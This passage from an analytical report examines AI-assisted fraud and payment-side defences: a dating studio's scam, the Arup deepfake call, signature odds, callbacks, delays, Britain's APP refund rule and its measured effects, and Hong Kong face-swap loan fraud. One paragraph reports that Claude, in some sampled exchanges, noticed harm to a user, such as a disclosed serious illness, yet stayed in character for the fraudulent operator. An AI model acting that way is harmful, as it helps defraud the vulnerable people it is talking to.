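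| Payment | 15 bank transfers | In-app coins, some bought through outside payment companies | Any method the victim can use |
| Cashing out | Five local bank accounts | Payment companies that pay the studio | New accounts that someone has to open |

The fraudsters used AI mostly to build trust, and a model for that purpose is easy to replace. The dating studio already used different companies' models to hold conversations, suggest replies to its hired workers and edit profile pictures.

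Anthropic was also badly placed to recognise the fraud from the conversations. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

The studio worked hard to protect its payments. Its apps showed one screen only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and the studio could hide the function that sent users to outside payment companies until the review was over. Anthropic shared the details with both stores, but it doesn't say how much users lost or which companies handled the money. A bank would have had little reason to stop these payments, since each was a small purchase from a real app. The payment companies could see many such purchases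 and any complaints about them, much as the spammers' banks could.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

C2PA signatures and watermarks would not have warned the Arup employee, because genuine video calls don't normally carry them either. Suppose that a share $s$ of genuine calls carries a valid signature and that fake calls never do. An unsigned call is then more likely to be fake than an average call, by a factor in the odds of

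$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Signatures on genuine calls would help detect fakes only once almost everyone used them. A missing signature raises the odds that a call is fake by about 5% if 5% of genuine calls are signed, which is useless when nearly all calls are honest, but a hundredfold if 99% are signed. A company could make this work internally by requiring executives to discuss payments only from their staff accounts on its own system. A mark left by the fraudster's AI tool would be better evidence, but a fraudster can choose a tool that leaves none.

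Hong Kong's police advised people to look for distortions after asking a caller to turn their head, to ask questions that only the real person could answer, and to phone to confirm any request for money. The head-turning test relies on flaws in the fake, so it becomes less useful as the tools improve. It would have worked against a recording, but a person on a call with several superiors may not feel able to ask.

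### Callbacks, names and delays

A callback rule requires whoever makes a payment to call the person who appears to have ordered it, using a number from the company's own directory. However good the fake is, the call goes to the real person. The rule fails if staff use a number from the fraudster's message, or if the supposed boss convinces them that the payment is too secret for a phone call. The Arup fraudsters' talk of confidential transactions may have served that purpose.

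The employee made 15 transfers, so the firm and its bank had many opportunities to check. If each transfer had carried a 20% chance of prompting someone else to ring the real finance chief, who would then have stopped everything, fewer than four transfers would have gone through on average. The firm would have lost about HK$51 million instead of HK$200 million. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, so they have to come from a second person, because 15 confirmations by the same deceived employee would all have failed together. Callbacks take place inside companies, and neither the British nor the Hong Kong fraud figures measure how often they work.

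Payee-name checks, such as Britain's Confirmation of Payee, compare the name the payer types with the name on the receiving account. They catch a fraudster who poses as a known supplier and gives a new account number, but not one who gives the account holder's true name and a false explanation of who that is. A fraudster impersonating a finance chief can easily invent such an explanation.

A delay gives the victim time to think and the bank time to investigate. It also holds up honest payments, and the rarer fraud is, the more honest payments are held for each scam caught. After Britain tightened its rules in October 2024, scams took about £116 of every £1 million that people sent over Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system. If a bank holds the riskiest-looking 1% of that money and catches half the scam payments by value, it holds £10,000 of every £1 million to catch £58,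 or about £170 of honest payments for each £1 of fraud. If every victim then changes their mind, the delay is worthwhile as long as it costs honest payers less than about 0.6% of the sums held. If only half do, the limit is about 0.3%.

### What happened when British banks had to pay

The £116 comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned. APP stands for authorised push payment, in which the victim sends the money. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of these scams up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's and recipient's firms each paying half. Like the American credit card rule that Anderljung and Hazell cite, the refund requirement gives a company that can see the payment a motive to stop it.

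Frontier estimates that the value of scams over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, from its 2023 level. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of smaller scams.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and relied on interviews and the pattern of the reductions. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut the rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. Frontier concludes that the rule worked best where firms had the most to lose. Part of the pattern could be statistical, since a firm tends to do better after an unusually bad year. But a fall of 94% is hard to explain that way, and one firm told Frontier that the prospect of paying refunds had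 led its chief executive to review all its controls. Its changes included payment holds, clearer name-check messages and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were around half what it had forecast, though no figure shows how much each control contributed.

The differences between firms also resemble the spam findings. Before the rule, the firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the lowest. Fraudsters evidently found some firms much more convenient than others for *mule accounts*, which receive and pass on stolen money. Requiring the recipient's firm to pay half the refund gave those firms a reason to find and close such accounts. This was the newest incentive in the scheme, since firms had generally paid nothing on incoming scams before.

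Critics also warned that people who expect a refund may take less care. Frontier found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour had affected the level of fraud, and only 24% of consumers surveyed knew about the policy. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had been careless.

### Two sets of British figures

The banking industry's figures seem to contradict Frontier's. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts the losses that banks and card companies report to their trade association. According to Payment Expert (2026), the report shows that losses to scams in which victims sent the money rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses to unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, fell by 5% to £703.4 million.

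The two sources disagree mainly because they date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and Frontier counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 probably concern payments made before the rule. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK fraud losses reach four-year high* reports that losses to investment scams, the kind most affected by this lag, rose by 40% to £221.5 million. When Frontier sorted its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

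This explanation also weakens Frontier's result. Investment scams made up 38% of UK Finance's total, and Frontier says it cannot yet tell whether they have fallen. A patient AI correspondent would also be most useful in these scams. If the refund rule reduced them too, the drop should start to appear in the figures as banks finish processing older claims.

Payment Expert also reports that the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted fraud, but this figure matches only the totals for unauthorised fraud, of which £1.68 billion was stopped and £703 million was lost. Unauthorised fraud involves stolen cards and hijacked accounts, where the bank can look for behaviour unlike the customer's. In a deepfake fraud, the real customer makes the payment from their usual device and believes it is legitimate.

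These totals don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. Frontier expects that fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. It therefore considers its estimate conservative, but it can't say by how much.

### Displacement and the bill

Some fraud moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses to scams that sent money abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Which?, a British consumer organisation, also points to a sharp rise in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also leaves out. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (2026) covers payments that other companies' apps start from a customer's bank account. Fraud on these payments was higher by value in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the average loss fell to £676. The changes could reflect displacement, growth in such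 payments, or a general turn towards smaller scams.

| Yearly effect of the British rule | Frontier's estimate |
|---|---|
| Reduction in scams that victims reported within six months | £73 million |
| Likely reduction in scams that victims report later | £18 million |
| Increase in scams that sent money abroad | −£39 million |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention, claims and reporting | −£44 million to −£56 million |
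| Net | −£4 million to £8 million |

The table counts the whole increase in scams abroad as an effect of the rule, which is a pessimistic assumption. On that basis, displacement cancelled 43% of the reduction, and firms' costs offset most of the rest. The result is so close to zero that quite small changes in the assumptions could reverse its sign. But the table leaves out the victims' distress, which Frontier couldn't value, and the growth in fraud that the rule may have prevented.

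It also leaves out the inconvenience to honest payers. Frontier found that stronger controls had made payments harder in some cases, but found little evidence of serious harm to consumers or businesses. Even so, a delayed house deposit might seriously harm the customer. The burden also falls on different people from those who benefit, because a bank under pressure to avoid refunds can become too cautious with customers whose payments merely look unusual.

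Some of the people Frontier interviewed objected that the rule charges only payment firms, although many scams begin on social networks or by phone. Which? makes the same complaint about Meta. A platform that shared the cost of refunds would have more reason to remove fraudulent adverts and profiles, which could stop scammers from reaching victims without affecting honest payments. But when a scam involves a long conversation across three services, it would be hard to decide how much of the refund each should pay.

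The rule would not have helped Arup. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, and its cap is far below the roughly $1.7 million average of those 15 transfers. A large company has to rely on its own procedures and whatever protection its bank offers.

### When AI opens the account

Hong Kong has no published estimate like Frontier's, and its crime counts can't show whether a payment control works. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* of October 2025, which covers fraud in general, reports 20,760 deception cases in the first half of that year, 4.3% more than in the same period a year earlier and about 48% of all recorded crime. Cases rose even though police already advised callbacks and ran a service for checking suspicious payees, but nobody knows how much they would have risen without these measures.

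Deepfakes made up very little of this. Between the start of 2023 and May 2024, the police recorded three fraud cases that involved them. In the third, fraudsters again played an altered video of a British finance chief, this time in a meeting of nearly 30 minutes, and a trading company's employee paid out almost HK$4 million. Three is probably too low, because other victims may not have realised that the face was false, but most fraudsters evidently managed without deepfakes.

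The 2023 case matters more for control at the point of payment. A syndicate used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, and obtained or sought about HK$200,000 before the police arrested nine people. If the same method opens bank accounts, AI makes mule accounts cheaper, while account closures and shared liability are meant to make them scarce. Better face checks would help for as long as they could detect the fakes. A limit on how much a new account can receive or send would still work after a face check had failed, although it would also inconvenience honest new customers. The five accounts in the Arup fraud received an average of HK$40 million each.
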